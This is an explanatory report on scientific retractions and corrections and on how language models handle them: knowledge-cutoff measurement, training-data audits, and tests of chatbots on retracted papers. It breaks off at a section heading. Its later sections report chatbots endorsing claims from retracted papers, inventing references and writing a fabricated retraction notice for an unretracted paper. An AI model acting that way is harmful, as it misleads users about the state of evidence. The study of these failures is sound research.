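A correction can be tiny. *Correction: When retraction replaces rebuttal* changes one citation from "2015" to "2015a" and prints the old sentence above the new one so readers can compare them. In November 2026, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine paused the release of their report on retractions because some references had authors' first names wrong. According to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), the cited works were real and supported the text, so the staff only had to fix the names.

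When an honest mistake changes the results but the underlying research is sound, a journal can retract the paper and publish a corrected version, as *La retractación de artículos científicos* describes. The *New England Journal of Medicine* did this in 2018 with a large trial of the Mediterranean diet, after the researchers found that some participants had not been randomly assigned to their groups. The corrected paper still reported fewer heart attacks, strokes and related deaths among people on the diet, but made a weaker claim that the diet was the cause. An AI system with access only to the retraction would withdraw a claim that the corrected paper largely supports.

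COPE advises editors to publish an expression of concern if a credible doubt about a paper is likely to take several months to resolve. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the journal may later decide that no change is needed, publish a correction or retraction, or report that it could not resolve the doubt. An expression of concern can therefore be permanent, for instance when the original data no longer exist, so its age doesn't show whether anyone is still investigating.

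### Who decides, and on what grounds

The journal's editor decides whether to retract an article, while the university decides whether anyone is to blame. Under guidance quoted in The Scholarly Kitchen, editors who are already confident that an article is unreliable should not wait for a university's misconduct inquiry. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between taking back a claim and admitting fault.

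The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) prefers that authors sign a retraction. If they refuse or are unable to, ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* allows the editor to sign alone. On Caponetto's account, the authors have not withdrawn their claims when only the editor signs.

Unreliable data are only one reason for a retraction. Inman's list also includes plagiarism, duplicate publication, copyright infringement, unethical research, compromised peer review and undisclosed conflicts of interest. COPE's 2025 guidelines add unverifiable authorship. COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) did not usually treat an ordinary dispute about who deserves credit as sufficient grounds.

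A retraction is therefore a judgement about a paper, and it may or may not be evidence about whether the paper's claims are true. In 2025 a toxicology journal retracted a review from 2000 that had found the weedkiller glyphosate safe, partly over allegations of ghostwriting. *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, whose signatories include members of the journal's editorial board, replies that a medical college had investigated those allegations and found no support for them. Resolving the dispute over authorship would not by itself settle whether glyphosate is safe.

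Problems with consent can be hard to separate from problems with data. *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance* counts 64 retractions and 270 expressions of concern for papers from a medical research institute in Marseille, mostly prompted by questions about ethics approval. In one case, a university representative told the editors that a study had not needed consent because it used existing records, and that the authors had wrongly described it as prospective. The editors found that this explanation did not fit the reported data, so the ethical question also became a reason to doubt the paper's account of its methods.

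Some notices concern a whole group of papers. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that one journal retracted 119 papers in October 2026 while investigating suspected paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fraudulent manuscripts. COPE wants such notices to identify the article as one of a group affected by the same manipulation, and wants editors to offer a new review to authors who may have had no part in the fraud. A group notice is good evidence that peer review failed, but it may not identify any number in a given paper as false.

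Under the guidelines, a meta-analysis also becomes a candidate for retraction if its conclusions rely on studies that journals have corrected or retracted. Doyle's program would find such dependencies automatically, but in publishing someone has to notice them.

### How a notice reaches readers

NISO's recommendations apply after an editor has decided to retract an article. The publisher should add "RETRACTED:" to the start of the article's title, both on the page and in the metadata (machine-readable details such as title, authors and date). The colon keeps software from misclassifying an article called "Retracted Teeth" as retracted. The publisher should also add a watermark and the retraction date to the PDF, but leave its text readable.

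The notice is a separate publication that anyone can read for free. It should have its own DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, and the notice and article should link to each other. Some publishers used one DOI for both, which makes it hard for a program to tell them apart. Others deleted the article's record instead of updating it.

Next, the publisher sends the new metadata to the databases and archives that hold copies of the article. Those services should show the retracted status on their web pages, in downloaded citations and in the data they provide to other programs through APIs. Where feasible, the publisher also tells people responsible for related work, such as a meta-analysis that used the article's data, and they decide how to respond.

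NISO lists 23 metadata fields for a retracted article, of which eight are essential and 14 are essential if available. It lists 20 for the retraction notice, of which eight are essential and two are essential if available. The reason for the retraction is among the fields that NISO only recommends, so a program that reads only the essential fields can identify a retracted paper without finding the reason. Privacy or other legal rules can also prevent a publisher from mentioning misconduct, and NISO warns that people and machines may wrongly take a missing label to mean that no misconduct occurred.

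Expressions of concern are easier to miss than retractions because publishers generally do not change the article's title or put a watermark on the PDF. A filter that looks only for "RETRACTED:" will not catch these articles, so a system has to follow the link to the notice or look up the DOI.

Crossref, a non-profit that registers DOIs for publishers, is one place to check whether an article has been corrected or retracted. Publishers can register a notice with Crossref and name the article it updates, but they do not always do so. The news site Retraction Watch built a database of retractions by searching publishers' websites. Crossref acquired the database in 2023, made it free to download and later added its records to the Crossref API. One query can now return both what publishers registered and what Retraction Watch found.

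The database held 55,237 items on 15 August 2024, according to *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (2025). The study excluded notices other than retractions, retractions that clearly involved no author error, papers that journals had republished, and items it could not match to the citation database Scopus, leaving 39,468 items. The total has continued to rise. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* reports more than 10,000 retractions in 2023, about twice as many as in 2020, with over 8,000 from a single publisher, Hindawi. A rise may mean more bad papers, but it may also mean that journals are retracting more of the ones they had already published.

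### How long a retraction takes

Papers are typically retracted about 2.4 years after publication, according to Retraction Watch data reported by Wen Lele (2026) in *China Science Daily*. Avi Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science site Hayadan, gives about three years. Neither figure measures how quickly journals act once they know about a problem, because journals seldom disclose when they first heard of it.

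COPE says a notice should appear "as soon as possible" but sets no deadline. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has exposed many unreliable papers, told Retraction Watch that this is too vague and that a notice should appear within weeks of the decision. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, replied that cases vary too much for a fixed limit. In 2026 the US National Academies proposed targets in *Corrections and Retractions*. Under these targets, an editor should assess a concern by week 4, either have published a final or interim notice or be deciding what to do by week 12, and resolve most cases by week 25.

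Expressions of concern are supposed to warn readers while a journal decides whether to retract an article, but they can arrive later than a typical retraction. *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* found a median of 2,444 days (6.7 years) between publication and the expression of concern for 97 articles. All of these cases involved conflicts of interest, which may take longer to come to light than faulty data.

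The delay before retraction makes a model's stored knowledge of retractions weakest for recent papers. Suppose a model's training data ends in June 2026 and includes a flawed paper from January 2025. With a delay of 2.4 years, the journal would retract the paper in mid-2027. Nothing in the training data would mark it as retracted, even if the developer had removed every paper known to be retracted by the time training data collection ended. Only a check made after the journal acted could reveal the retraction.

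### Citation after retraction

Researchers often keep citing a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction. In *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report*, Schneider, Ye and colleagues (2020) tracked citations of a 2005 trial of omega-3 supplements for patients with chronic lung disease, which the journal retracted in 2008 because of falsified data. Of the 112 later citing papers whose wording they could examine, 107 (96%) did not mention the retraction, and 44 of those 107 described the trial in detail. Only one of the eight databases they tested consistently took readers to the full text of the retraction notice.

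A larger study suggests that this trial was not unusual. For *Continued use of retracted papers* (2021), Hsiao and Schneider collected 7,813 retracted papers from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and extracted passages citing them in open-access articles. Of 13,252 passages published after the retraction, 722 (5.4%) acknowledged it. Some authors had probably finished writing before the notice appeared, and an article that acknowledges the retraction in one passage may cite the paper again in another. These explanations could account for some of the passages that did not mention the retraction, but are very unlikely to account for all of them.

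Counting citations without reading them can mislead. *Correcciones post-publicación y retracciones*, a course from Peru's science council, CONCYTEC, reproduces Retraction Watch's November 2025 list of the ten most-cited retracted papers. The Mediterranean diet trial has been cited 929 times since its retraction, but many of the citing authors may have relied on the replacement. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine with autism was cited 644 times before its retraction and has been cited 1,115 times since, and many authors cite it as an example of discredited research.

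The list also shows that a paper can collect nearly all its citations before it is retracted. A 2002 paper on adult stem cells had 4,491 citations before *Nature* retracted it in 2024, and only 29 afterwards. If every researcher had stopped citing it on the day of the notice, it would have lost less than 1% of its citations. Language models also learn from the papers that cite it, so removing the retracted paper from the training data would not remove its claims.

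Wikipedia has a similar problem, although anyone can correct it in minutes. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, combined the edit histories of English Wikipedia with retraction records and identified 1,181 citations of retracted papers. They classed 71.6% as problematic because an editor had either added the citation before the retraction or added it afterwards without mentioning the retraction. The problematic citations lasted a median of 1,344 days, about 3.7 years. Citations tended to be corrected faster when there were signs of public attention, and more slowly when other researchers had cited the paper more often. These associations do not show that academic prestige itself discouraged editors from making changes.

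Suppose a chatbot's web search returns a Wikipedia article and three papers that repeat a retracted finding. Checking those four sources for retractions would not reveal the problem, because none of them is the retracted paper. The system has to find the study they rely on and check whether the journal has retracted it.

### How often the conclusion changes

The VITALITY study measured what happens when reviewers take retracted trials out of the evidence. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) published it in the *BMJ* as *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They began with 1,330 retracted randomised trials and searched for systematic reviews that had included the trials' results in their calculations. This produced 847 reviews containing 3,902 meta-analyses that the team could reproduce. The team then recalculated each meta-analysis without the retracted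 trials:

| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The estimated effect reversed direction | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance changed | 16.0% |
| Both changed | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

Meta-analyses with fewer studies changed more. The distorted evidence also reached doctors through 157 clinical guidelines, which had used 68 reviews whose conclusions were affected by the retracted trials.

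About five in six meta-analyses kept the same result on statistical significance. It would therefore be better for a system to recalculate each result without the retracted trial than to withdraw every claim whose evidence included one, since other trials would still support many of those claims. Ignoring retractions would make the system wrong often enough to matter, particularly where only two or three trials exist.

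A result can lose significance just because fewer patients remain, which does not show that the treatment fails. An estimate close to zero can reverse direction after a trivial change. The team also removed trials retracted for any reason, including some whose data may have been sound, so the percentages probably do not measure the influence of false data alone.

### How an AI system should use a notice

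The reason for a retraction determines how much evidence the system should remove. In the supplement example, retracting the first study for unreliable data reduced the odds from 24:1 to 6:1. If the journal instead retracts that study because its results had already appeared in another paper, the odds should stay at 24:1, since one legitimate copy of the results remains.

Retractions for lack of consent are harder to handle because the measurements may be accurate, and the notice gives no grounds for calling them unreliable. But there are good ethical reasons not to use data from people who never agreed to take part, so the system should report the reason for the retraction and let a reviewer decide. If the notice gives no reason, it seems safest to leave the study out until someone finds out why it was retracted. In every case, the system should check for a replacement before it tells users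 that a claim has lost its support.

Under ICMJE's rules, nobody can assume that an author's earlier work is valid after a finding of fraud. The system should therefore give less weight to that work too, even if it has no notice of its own.

The absence of a notice is weak evidence of a paper's quality. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a study of more than 17,000 publications that readers had reported on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Only 21.5% of them had received a correction. A PubPeer report does not prove that a paper is wrong, so this figure cannot show how many corrections were missing.

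*High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* provides a better test because its investigators examined the articles themselves. They found problems in 243 articles on a type of brain haemorrhage and reported them to the journals. By the end of July 2025, the journals had corrected 55 of the articles, retracted 19, issued expressions of concern about seven and marked five as under investigation. At least 157, or 65%, still had no warning.

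These numbers can be used to estimate how much more an AI system should trust a paper that has no notice. If sound papers never receive a notice and 65% of problematic papers have none, a sound paper is about 1.5 times (1/0.65) as likely as a problematic one to have no notice. But most of the journals' actions were responses to the investigators. Journals issued only nine corrections and three retractions independently, so without the investigation 231 of the 243 articles would have had no notice. In a field that nobody has audited, the ratio would therefore be about 1.05 (243/231), and finding no retraction would be almost no evidence that a paper is sound. The exact ratio will differ elsewhere, because the articles all came from one specialty and some of the image problems may not have affected the findings.

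NISO's rules could also govern an AI system's own stored verdicts. A withdrawn verdict would stay readable under a prominent label, with a link to a separate, dated notice that gives the reason. Programs that had copied the verdict would receive the notice automatically. The system should avoid unannounced changes like the one made to one of the haemorrhage articles, where the journal replaced a faulty image without telling readers and added a correction notice only months later, after the investigators complained.

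## Audits of training data and cutoff dates: how old a model's knowledge is

A journal's notice can change a model's stored knowledge only if it is in the text the developer trains on. Some researchers question trained models to find out how recent their knowledge is, and others search training data for corrections that should be there. Their results suggest that a stated cutoff is a poor guide to what a model can safely assert.

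### Dating a model by the text it predicts best

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way to measure it. A Wikipedia article such as the one on Liverpool changes constantly, and a model should be best at predicting the version that appeared most often in its training data. The standard measure of how well a model predicts a text is perplexity. For a text of *N* fragments, *w*₁ to *w*_N, it is

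perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁))

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each fragment after reading the ones before it. A model that gave every fragment a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Better predictions give lower numbers.

Cheng and colleagues measured the effective cutoff for Wikipedia in four steps:

1. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023.
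2. They calculated the model's perplexity on the opening of each version.
3. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest.
4. They took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

The lowest point is often broad, so they advise reading the result as a range of dates.

For three families of models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, the method gave an effective Wikipedia cutoff of March 2020, which is the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. RedPajama's developers had included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted the articles as they stood in mid-2019. FalconRW's developers had removed every page on Wikipedia's own site from the training data. The model still had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia, around January 2020, because other websites had copied the articles.

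### Why old copies outnumber new ones

Much of the text in these datasets comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that repeatedly copies large parts of the web. A crawl made in 2023 collects whatever is online in 2023, including pages unchanged since 2016. Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's training data for Wikipedia articles and found that over 80% of the copies were versions from before 2023. Adding a newer crawl therefore brings in more old pages as well as new ones.

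Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss many. One dataset, C4, was meant to keep only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage, yet it contained two copies of a document that differed only in their spacing. Two versions of an article from different years are even harder to catch, because their wording differs. Removing duplicates can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile was deliberately built with three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. Models trained on a deduplicated Pile had an earlier effective cutoff, because the extra copies no longer outweighed older versions of the articles from the web.

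A recent correction may be in the training data and still have little influence on the model's answer. If a trial overturned a ten-year-old medical claim two months before the cutoff, there are ten years of web pages repeating the claim and only two months of coverage of the trial.

### Dating a model by its answers

Measuring perplexity requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide. Pęzik and colleagues designed LLMLagBench to need only the model's answers. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025, then chose 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week. They told each model to write "I don't know" when it did not know the answer. A second model graded every answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and its grades matched those of two human annotators well on a sample of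 500 questions. An algorithm then looked for dates when the average score suddenly changed. It divided the series into segments with similar scores and applied a penalty for each extra division to avoid treating every run of wrong answers as a cutoff.

For GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025, the average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023. OpenAI's stated cutoff for the model is July 2024, ten months later. When asked directly, the model gave September 2021. Some other models from 2024 and 2025 came closer to agreement:

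| Model | Developer's date | Dates when the score dropped | Date the model gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March and June 2024 | July 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | April 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 | Late 2023 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

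September 2021 is also the cutoff OpenAI gave for GPT-3.5, a much older model, so GPT-OSS-120B may have picked up the date from text about GPT-3.5 or written by it. A system that dates its claims "as of my cutoff" should take the date from the developer or from a test, because the model's own answer may be wrong by years.

GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of the questions about events after September 2023 and was usually wrong on the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions after its second drop. Neither model could supply the answer about an event it had no data on, but a user would therefore have been much safer asking Claude Sonnet 4.

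Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two drops, such as Claude Sonnet 4, may have been trained in separate stages on data of different ages. But at least eleven models from nine companies had their first drop between 19 and 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a stage of training with data from the same week. The questions may instead become harder at that point, or the companies may have used much of the same web data.

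The September 2023 date for GPT-OSS-120B is also less certain than it looks. The model scored only 0.72 out of 2 on earlier events, compared with 1.67 for Grok 4, so it recalled news from any period poorly. It may well have trained on text from 2024, as OpenAI's date implies, without learning enough from it to answer questions. The test finds the date at which recall drops, which can be earlier than the date of the last training document. The questions all came from British and American news outlets, about half from the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*, so a model's knowledge of tax law or cardiology could be older or newer than its knowledge of celebrity deaths.

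A model's weights may also contain information from after its stated cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 by asking when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November. The researchers acknowledge that this could have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a possible visit in October. But they note that a developer's date may cover only the main stage of training, and later training on data from users can add a little newer information. They treat only the release date as a firm upper limit on how recent the information in the weights can be.

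### Two official cutoffs for one model

Anthropic publishes both the date when each model's training data ends and a reliable knowledge cutoff, which it defines as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives July 2025 as the end of the training data and February 2025 as the reliable cutoff.

The mix of training data probably explains the five-month difference. According to InfoQ (2025), the public web data for Haiku 4.5 ran through February 2025. Anthropic also used data from other companies, paid contractors and consenting users, along with data it generated itself. If some of this other data dates from July, then July is the correct end date for the training data as a whole. But data such as a contractor's coding exercise from July would contain little of that month's news.

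Users may see only the later date. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists July 2025 for Haiku 4.5 but not February, which is the better date for deciding whether the model may state something flatly. For Claude Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026, but old web pages could still give the model an earlier effective cutoff on a particular subject.

### Facts that the system prompt adds

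Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 5 contains a notice about the 2026 export controls and a correction that matters more to users. Anthropic tells Claude to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders because the helpline of another organisation, NEDA, "has been permanently disconnected". Training data presumably still contains many old pages recommending the NEDA helpline, which this instruction has to override.

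A notice in a prompt can also become outdated. Willison quoted the notice about export controls on 9 August 2026, and the prompt of 9 November had the same wording. Anthropic partly guards against this by telling Claude to search for newer information if it can, and otherwise to suggest that the user check the company's site.

Anthropic applies its prompt updates to its own website and apps but not to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Two people can therefore use the same model on the same day and get different answers about a recent event. This can also mislead auditors, because a test run in the chat app measures the effect of the prompt as well as the weights.

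### When the newer fact is in the weights but loses

When a model has learned a newer fact but still gives the older one, *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* calls it parametric temporal conflict. Let *q* be a question such as "Who is the head of state of Peru?", and let *c* be a cue that gives the question a date. A model is in conflict if

*P*(old answer | *q*) > *P*(new answer | *q*)

but

*P*(new answer | *q*, *c*) ≫ *P*(old answer | *q*, *c*)

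In other words, the old name is more probable without a date and the new name is much more probable with one.

The test used 8,746 handovers from Wikidata between holders of posts such as head of state, chief executive and football coach. The researchers ran it on four models that had not gone through chat training and had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the probabilities of the two holders' names instead of letting the models write freely, because the models often produced no name that way.

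Among the cases where a model could produce the newer name, 4–10% were conflicts, depending on the model. Heads of state had the highest conflict rate in every model. Opening the prompt with a date, such as "In 2024:", recovered the newer name in 61–81% of the conflicts, while an instruction to answer with the most up-to-date fact recovered it in only 15–42%. Adding the date also left 93–98% of the answers in a comparison group unchanged, so a system could routinely add today's date to questions about office-holders without much harm.

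The 61–81% figure makes adding a date look like a better fix for outdated answers than it is. The researchers identified the conflicts by checking that a slightly differently worded date reversed the model's preference, so it is unsurprising that a date then worked in most of them. Confirmed conflicts were also a small part of the problem. The models gave the former holder the higher probability in 53–54% of all 8,746 cases, but only 101 to 596 cases per model were confirmed conflicts. In most of the others, there was no good evidence that the model could produce the newer name confidently, and it would have needed retrieval. The researchers also could not tell in advance which questions would produce a conflict, since their automatic detector did little better than chance.

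### Corrections missing from public datasets

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for specific official corrections in public datasets that developers use to train models. The audit covered three sources that publish corrections systematically. The European Union issues corrigenda, which state how a passage of a law should read but leave the original publication unchanged. The editors of the RFC series, which defines Internet standards, publish errata and mark some as verified. The third source was the Retraction Watch database.

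| What Gracia looked for | Dataset | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in EU law since corrected | EurlexResources, a legal dataset | 1,989 of 2,082 testable errors (95.5%) still uncorrected |
| Errors in EU law since corrected | FineWeb-2, web pages in French and Italian | At least 124 of 1,764 errors (7.0%) still copied |
| Verified errors in Internet standards | A sample of FineWeb, English web pages | At least 60 of 2,321 errors (2.6%) still copied |
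| Retracted papers | peS2o, a scientific dataset | About 12,200 of 38,422 papers present, 79% of them with no mention of the retraction |

The 95.5% is less surprising given that the legal dataset holds laws as first published, and Gracia found no corrigendum in the 337,204 documents checked. In a random sample of 100 missing corrections, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Scope is the most debatable category, and without it the number falls to 20. Of the 46, 21 concerned laws still in force. The French version of a 2002 directive, for example, required certain records to be kept for "at least one year", but the corrected text says two.

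The web results are minimum counts because, for each EU correction with possible copies, the audit examined at most five pages and stopped at the first confirmed one. A later check lowered the count from 124 pages to about 116. Of the original 124, 91% were outside EU websites, where a corrected version on the official site would not help. The result for Internet standards depends heavily on which date is used. Gracia counted pages collected more than a month after someone reported the error. Counting only from the last update to the erratum leaves 2 of the 60, mostly because a migration in 2019 changed many of those update dates.

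The figure of 12,200 counts retracted papers, and papers can be retracted for reasons other than false findings. Of the papers the search matched, retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%, with some notices giving several reasons. A dataset builder could still flag most retracted papers using OpenAlex, a free index of research, which marked 392 of a separate sample of 397 as retracted.

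### Wrong versions, right versions and labels

Gracia then wrote 59 questions about serious corrections in EU law and put them to five models, ranging from Mistral 7B to Qwen3 235B, without supplying any documents. Of the 295 answers, 57 matched the uncorrected text, 70 matched the corrected text, and 168 matched neither. Only one answer was an admission of not knowing. Of the 127 answers that matched either version, 45% were therefore wrong, with an uncertainty range of 31–60%. The error rate was 53% for corrections of scope and 32% for the rest, and larger models did not do visibly better.

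An error rate of 45% between two versions is about what guessing would produce. To see whether the models could tell which text applied, Gracia showed them both passages side by side and asked for A or B, repeating each question with the order reversed:

| What the models saw | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| The two passages alone | 53.4% |
| The passages and the name of the law | 53.4% |
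| The passages, each labelled as the original or the corrigendum, with its date | 92.9% |

Without labels, the four larger models mostly chose by position, answering B 82–95% of the time. With labels, they chose the corrected text 99–100% of the time, while Mistral 7B chose it only 65% of the time. This was an easy test, because the prompt explained that one passage came from a corrigendum and the label identified which one. It still shows that the larger models could use this information when they had it, but not that the same label would work in training data or on one of several retrieved documents.

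Gracia published the predictions and checks with the results, so the weak points are easy to find. Six controls failed. In the search of the legal dataset, for instance, only 24 of 30 sampled matches passed, so Gracia changed the search rule and then got 30 out of 30 on a new sample. The 95.5% figure depends on the changed rule. Gracia also twice failed to estimate how often errors circulate on the web, and used minimum counts instead. For retracted papers, 25 of 30 matches passed, and a larger check then confirmed 145 of 150.

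One AI model, Claude, did nearly all the reading, classifying and grading, and other sessions of the same model checked its work. Two sessions of Claude agreed on the seriousness of 95.8% of the corrections, but they could share the same misunderstanding of EU law. Gracia had planned a review by a lawyer but instead used ChatGPT and Gemini, which could see Claude's classifications. The only human reviewer was a law student who checked the published legal examples, six model answers and three sentences of the discussion. Gracia is also a co-founder of Loxyn, a company that develops the measuring tool used in the audit, sells businesses knowledge tools aimed at the same problem, and has filed patent applications. The data and scripts are public, so others can rerun the text searches, which makes the dataset counts more trustworthy than the judgements of seriousness.

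### Tracing an answer back to a document

A model that repeats an error found in a dataset did not necessarily learn it there. Gracia tested this by comparing a language model trained on a legal collection that includes EurlexResources with the general model it was built from. Gracia predicted that the legal model would favour the uncorrected wording at least 5 percentage points more often. Across 1,602 pairs of passages, the legal model favoured that wording 53.0% of the time and the general model 54.6%. The difference was in the opposite direction from the prediction and small enough to be chance.

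The uncorrected text could have entered a model's training data from many other places, since the EU leaves the original online and other sites copy it. The model could also have guessed. None of the 59 questions covered passages that never needed correcting, so there is no baseline for how often these models get EU law wrong. To show that one document caused one answer, a researcher would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training data included that document. The comparison of the Pile with its deduplicated version comes close to this, but it shows an effect averaged over thousands of articles. The developers of most commercial models do not publish the training data that outsiders would need to start such an experiment.

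When a journal retracts a paper, a developer can search the training data for it, but the search will not identify which of the model's answers depend on the paper. The developer has to ask the system relevant questions and see whether it still makes the paper's claims.

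## Tests of chatbots and research tools on retracted papers and breaking news

Since 2024, researchers and journalists have asked chatbots questions of this kind, mostly about retracted papers. Their results are hard to compare because a system can handle a retracted paper properly in several ways. It can warn users without being asked when it uses the paper, confirm the retraction when a user asks about it, or leave the paper out of its answer. The unprompted warning matters most to ordinary users, because people who don't suspect a paper won't ask whether a journal has retracted it.

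### Warnings that nobody asked for

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in September 2024 on 217 papers that had drawn heavy attention from news sites, Wikipedia and social media. Journals had retracted 173 of them, and the others had corrections, expressions of concern or serious public criticism. The researchers asked the model 30 times to grade each paper from its title and abstract, on the four-star scale that the UK uses to assess its universities.

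None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. For 73% of the papers, the average grade was between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). The model's cutoff does not explain this, because only eight papers first drew serious criticism after that date. Two other papers were accidentally submitted with a retraction notice in place of the abstract, and they averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars. The model may therefore have been able to use a retraction notice in its input, although a notice also contains no research to grade.

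Asking a model to grade a paper is an indirect test of whether it knows about a retraction, since it might know and still leave the retraction out of a report on quality. In *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, Khedkar quotes Thelwall's reason for not asking about retractions directly: "that's not what a user would do".

The team then took 61 claims from the retracted papers, leaving out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical breaches, and asked the model ten times whether each claim was true. About 66% of the 610 answers were favourable, calling the claim true, partly true or consistent with research, and only 1% called it false. The 66% is not an error rate, because a claim from a retracted paper can still be true, and the researchers did not compare these claims with claims from sound papers. For most of the claims, the best answer was probably that the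 evidence is no longer good enough to say. About 28% of the answers came close to that, calling the claim uncertain, not established or unsupported.

The model affirmed at least one false claim, about *Acinonyx kurteni*, supposedly the earliest known cheetah. The species was known from a single fossil that turned out to be a forgery, and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, obtained more warnings. They asked each of three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. Each question described a paper's conclusion and asked which study had reached it, so the correct answer was the retracted paper.

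| Model | Answers based on a retracted paper | Answers that noted the retraction | Answers with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

GPT-4o mentioned the retraction unprompted in 62% of the answers that used a retracted paper, and Grok 3 did so in 46%. Both had an easier task than GPT-4o mini, because a question about one specific study gives a chatbot more reason to describe that study's history. They may also have looked the papers up online.

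DeepSeek-V3 used the fewest retracted papers of the three systems because it could hardly find any papers at all. It failed to identify any of the 20 sound papers that Yao and colleagues used for comparison, and invented a reference for each. A test that scores systems on leaving out retracted papers therefore needs a comparison group of sound ones.

### Asking whether a journal has retracted a paper

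Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested this directly with three models that ran offline and so had only their stored knowledge. He used the 161 papers from the earlier set that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' stated cutoffs. GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). All three models recognised the same 14 retractions, and 125 were missed by all three.

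Two features of the prompt may have lowered these figures. It instructed the models to answer from the title and abstract, and many replied that this text showed no sign of a retraction. It also required a yes or no answer, so a model with no information about a paper had no way to indicate this.

Thelwall also asked about 34,070 papers from eight journals, nearly all of them sound. Given only the title and abstract, the models wrongly called a sound paper retracted 28 times in nearly 49,000 usable answers. Given the full text, they did so 55 times, about 0.1% of the usable answers, though nearly half the replies were missing or in the wrong format. Three of the papers had been retracted and had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. The models identified these retractions in eight of nine attempts with the full text. This fits Gracia's result with labelled passages and is a good reason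 for publishers to follow NISO's rule about titles.

A "no" from an offline model is only weak evidence that a paper is sound. GPT OSS 120B failed to recognise 82% of the retracted papers and answered "no" for nearly all the sound ones, so a "no" was only about 1.2 times as likely for a sound paper as for a retracted one. A "yes" was far more likely for a retracted paper, but the reasons given were usually wrong. In one case a model wrote an entire retraction notice, with a journal, a partial DOI and a list of plagiarised sources, for a paper that nobody had retracted. Thelwall thinks people can safely ignore such false accusations, but a reader can't tell which ones are false without looking them up, so it would be better to treat a "yes" as a reason to check.

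False accusations were much more common in a study by Konradin Metze, of the State University of Campinas in Brazil, and his colleagues. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that they gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which ones had been retracted. The list contained the 50 most-cited retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher who has more retractions than anyone else, along with his 50 most-cited unretracted papers and 32 papers by other people called J. Boldt.

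On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly listed as retracted almost 18% of Boldt's other papers and about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. These averages imply that at least three in ten of the papers a typical chatbot called retracted had not been. Boldt's reputation probably explains much of the difference between 18% and Thelwall's 0.1%. The question may also have contributed, because it implied that some papers on the list had been retracted. ICMJE's rules support treating the rest of such an author's work with caution, but a chatbot still has no right to assert that a journal has retracted it.

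When the team questioned seven of the chatbots again three months later, some replies put papers in a new category, such as "worth double-checking". Metze considers this hedging useless in practice. That seems too harsh when a chatbot cannot look anything up, because it has no right to assert anything stronger, though a chatbot with web search should have checked the papers itself.

### Tools built for research

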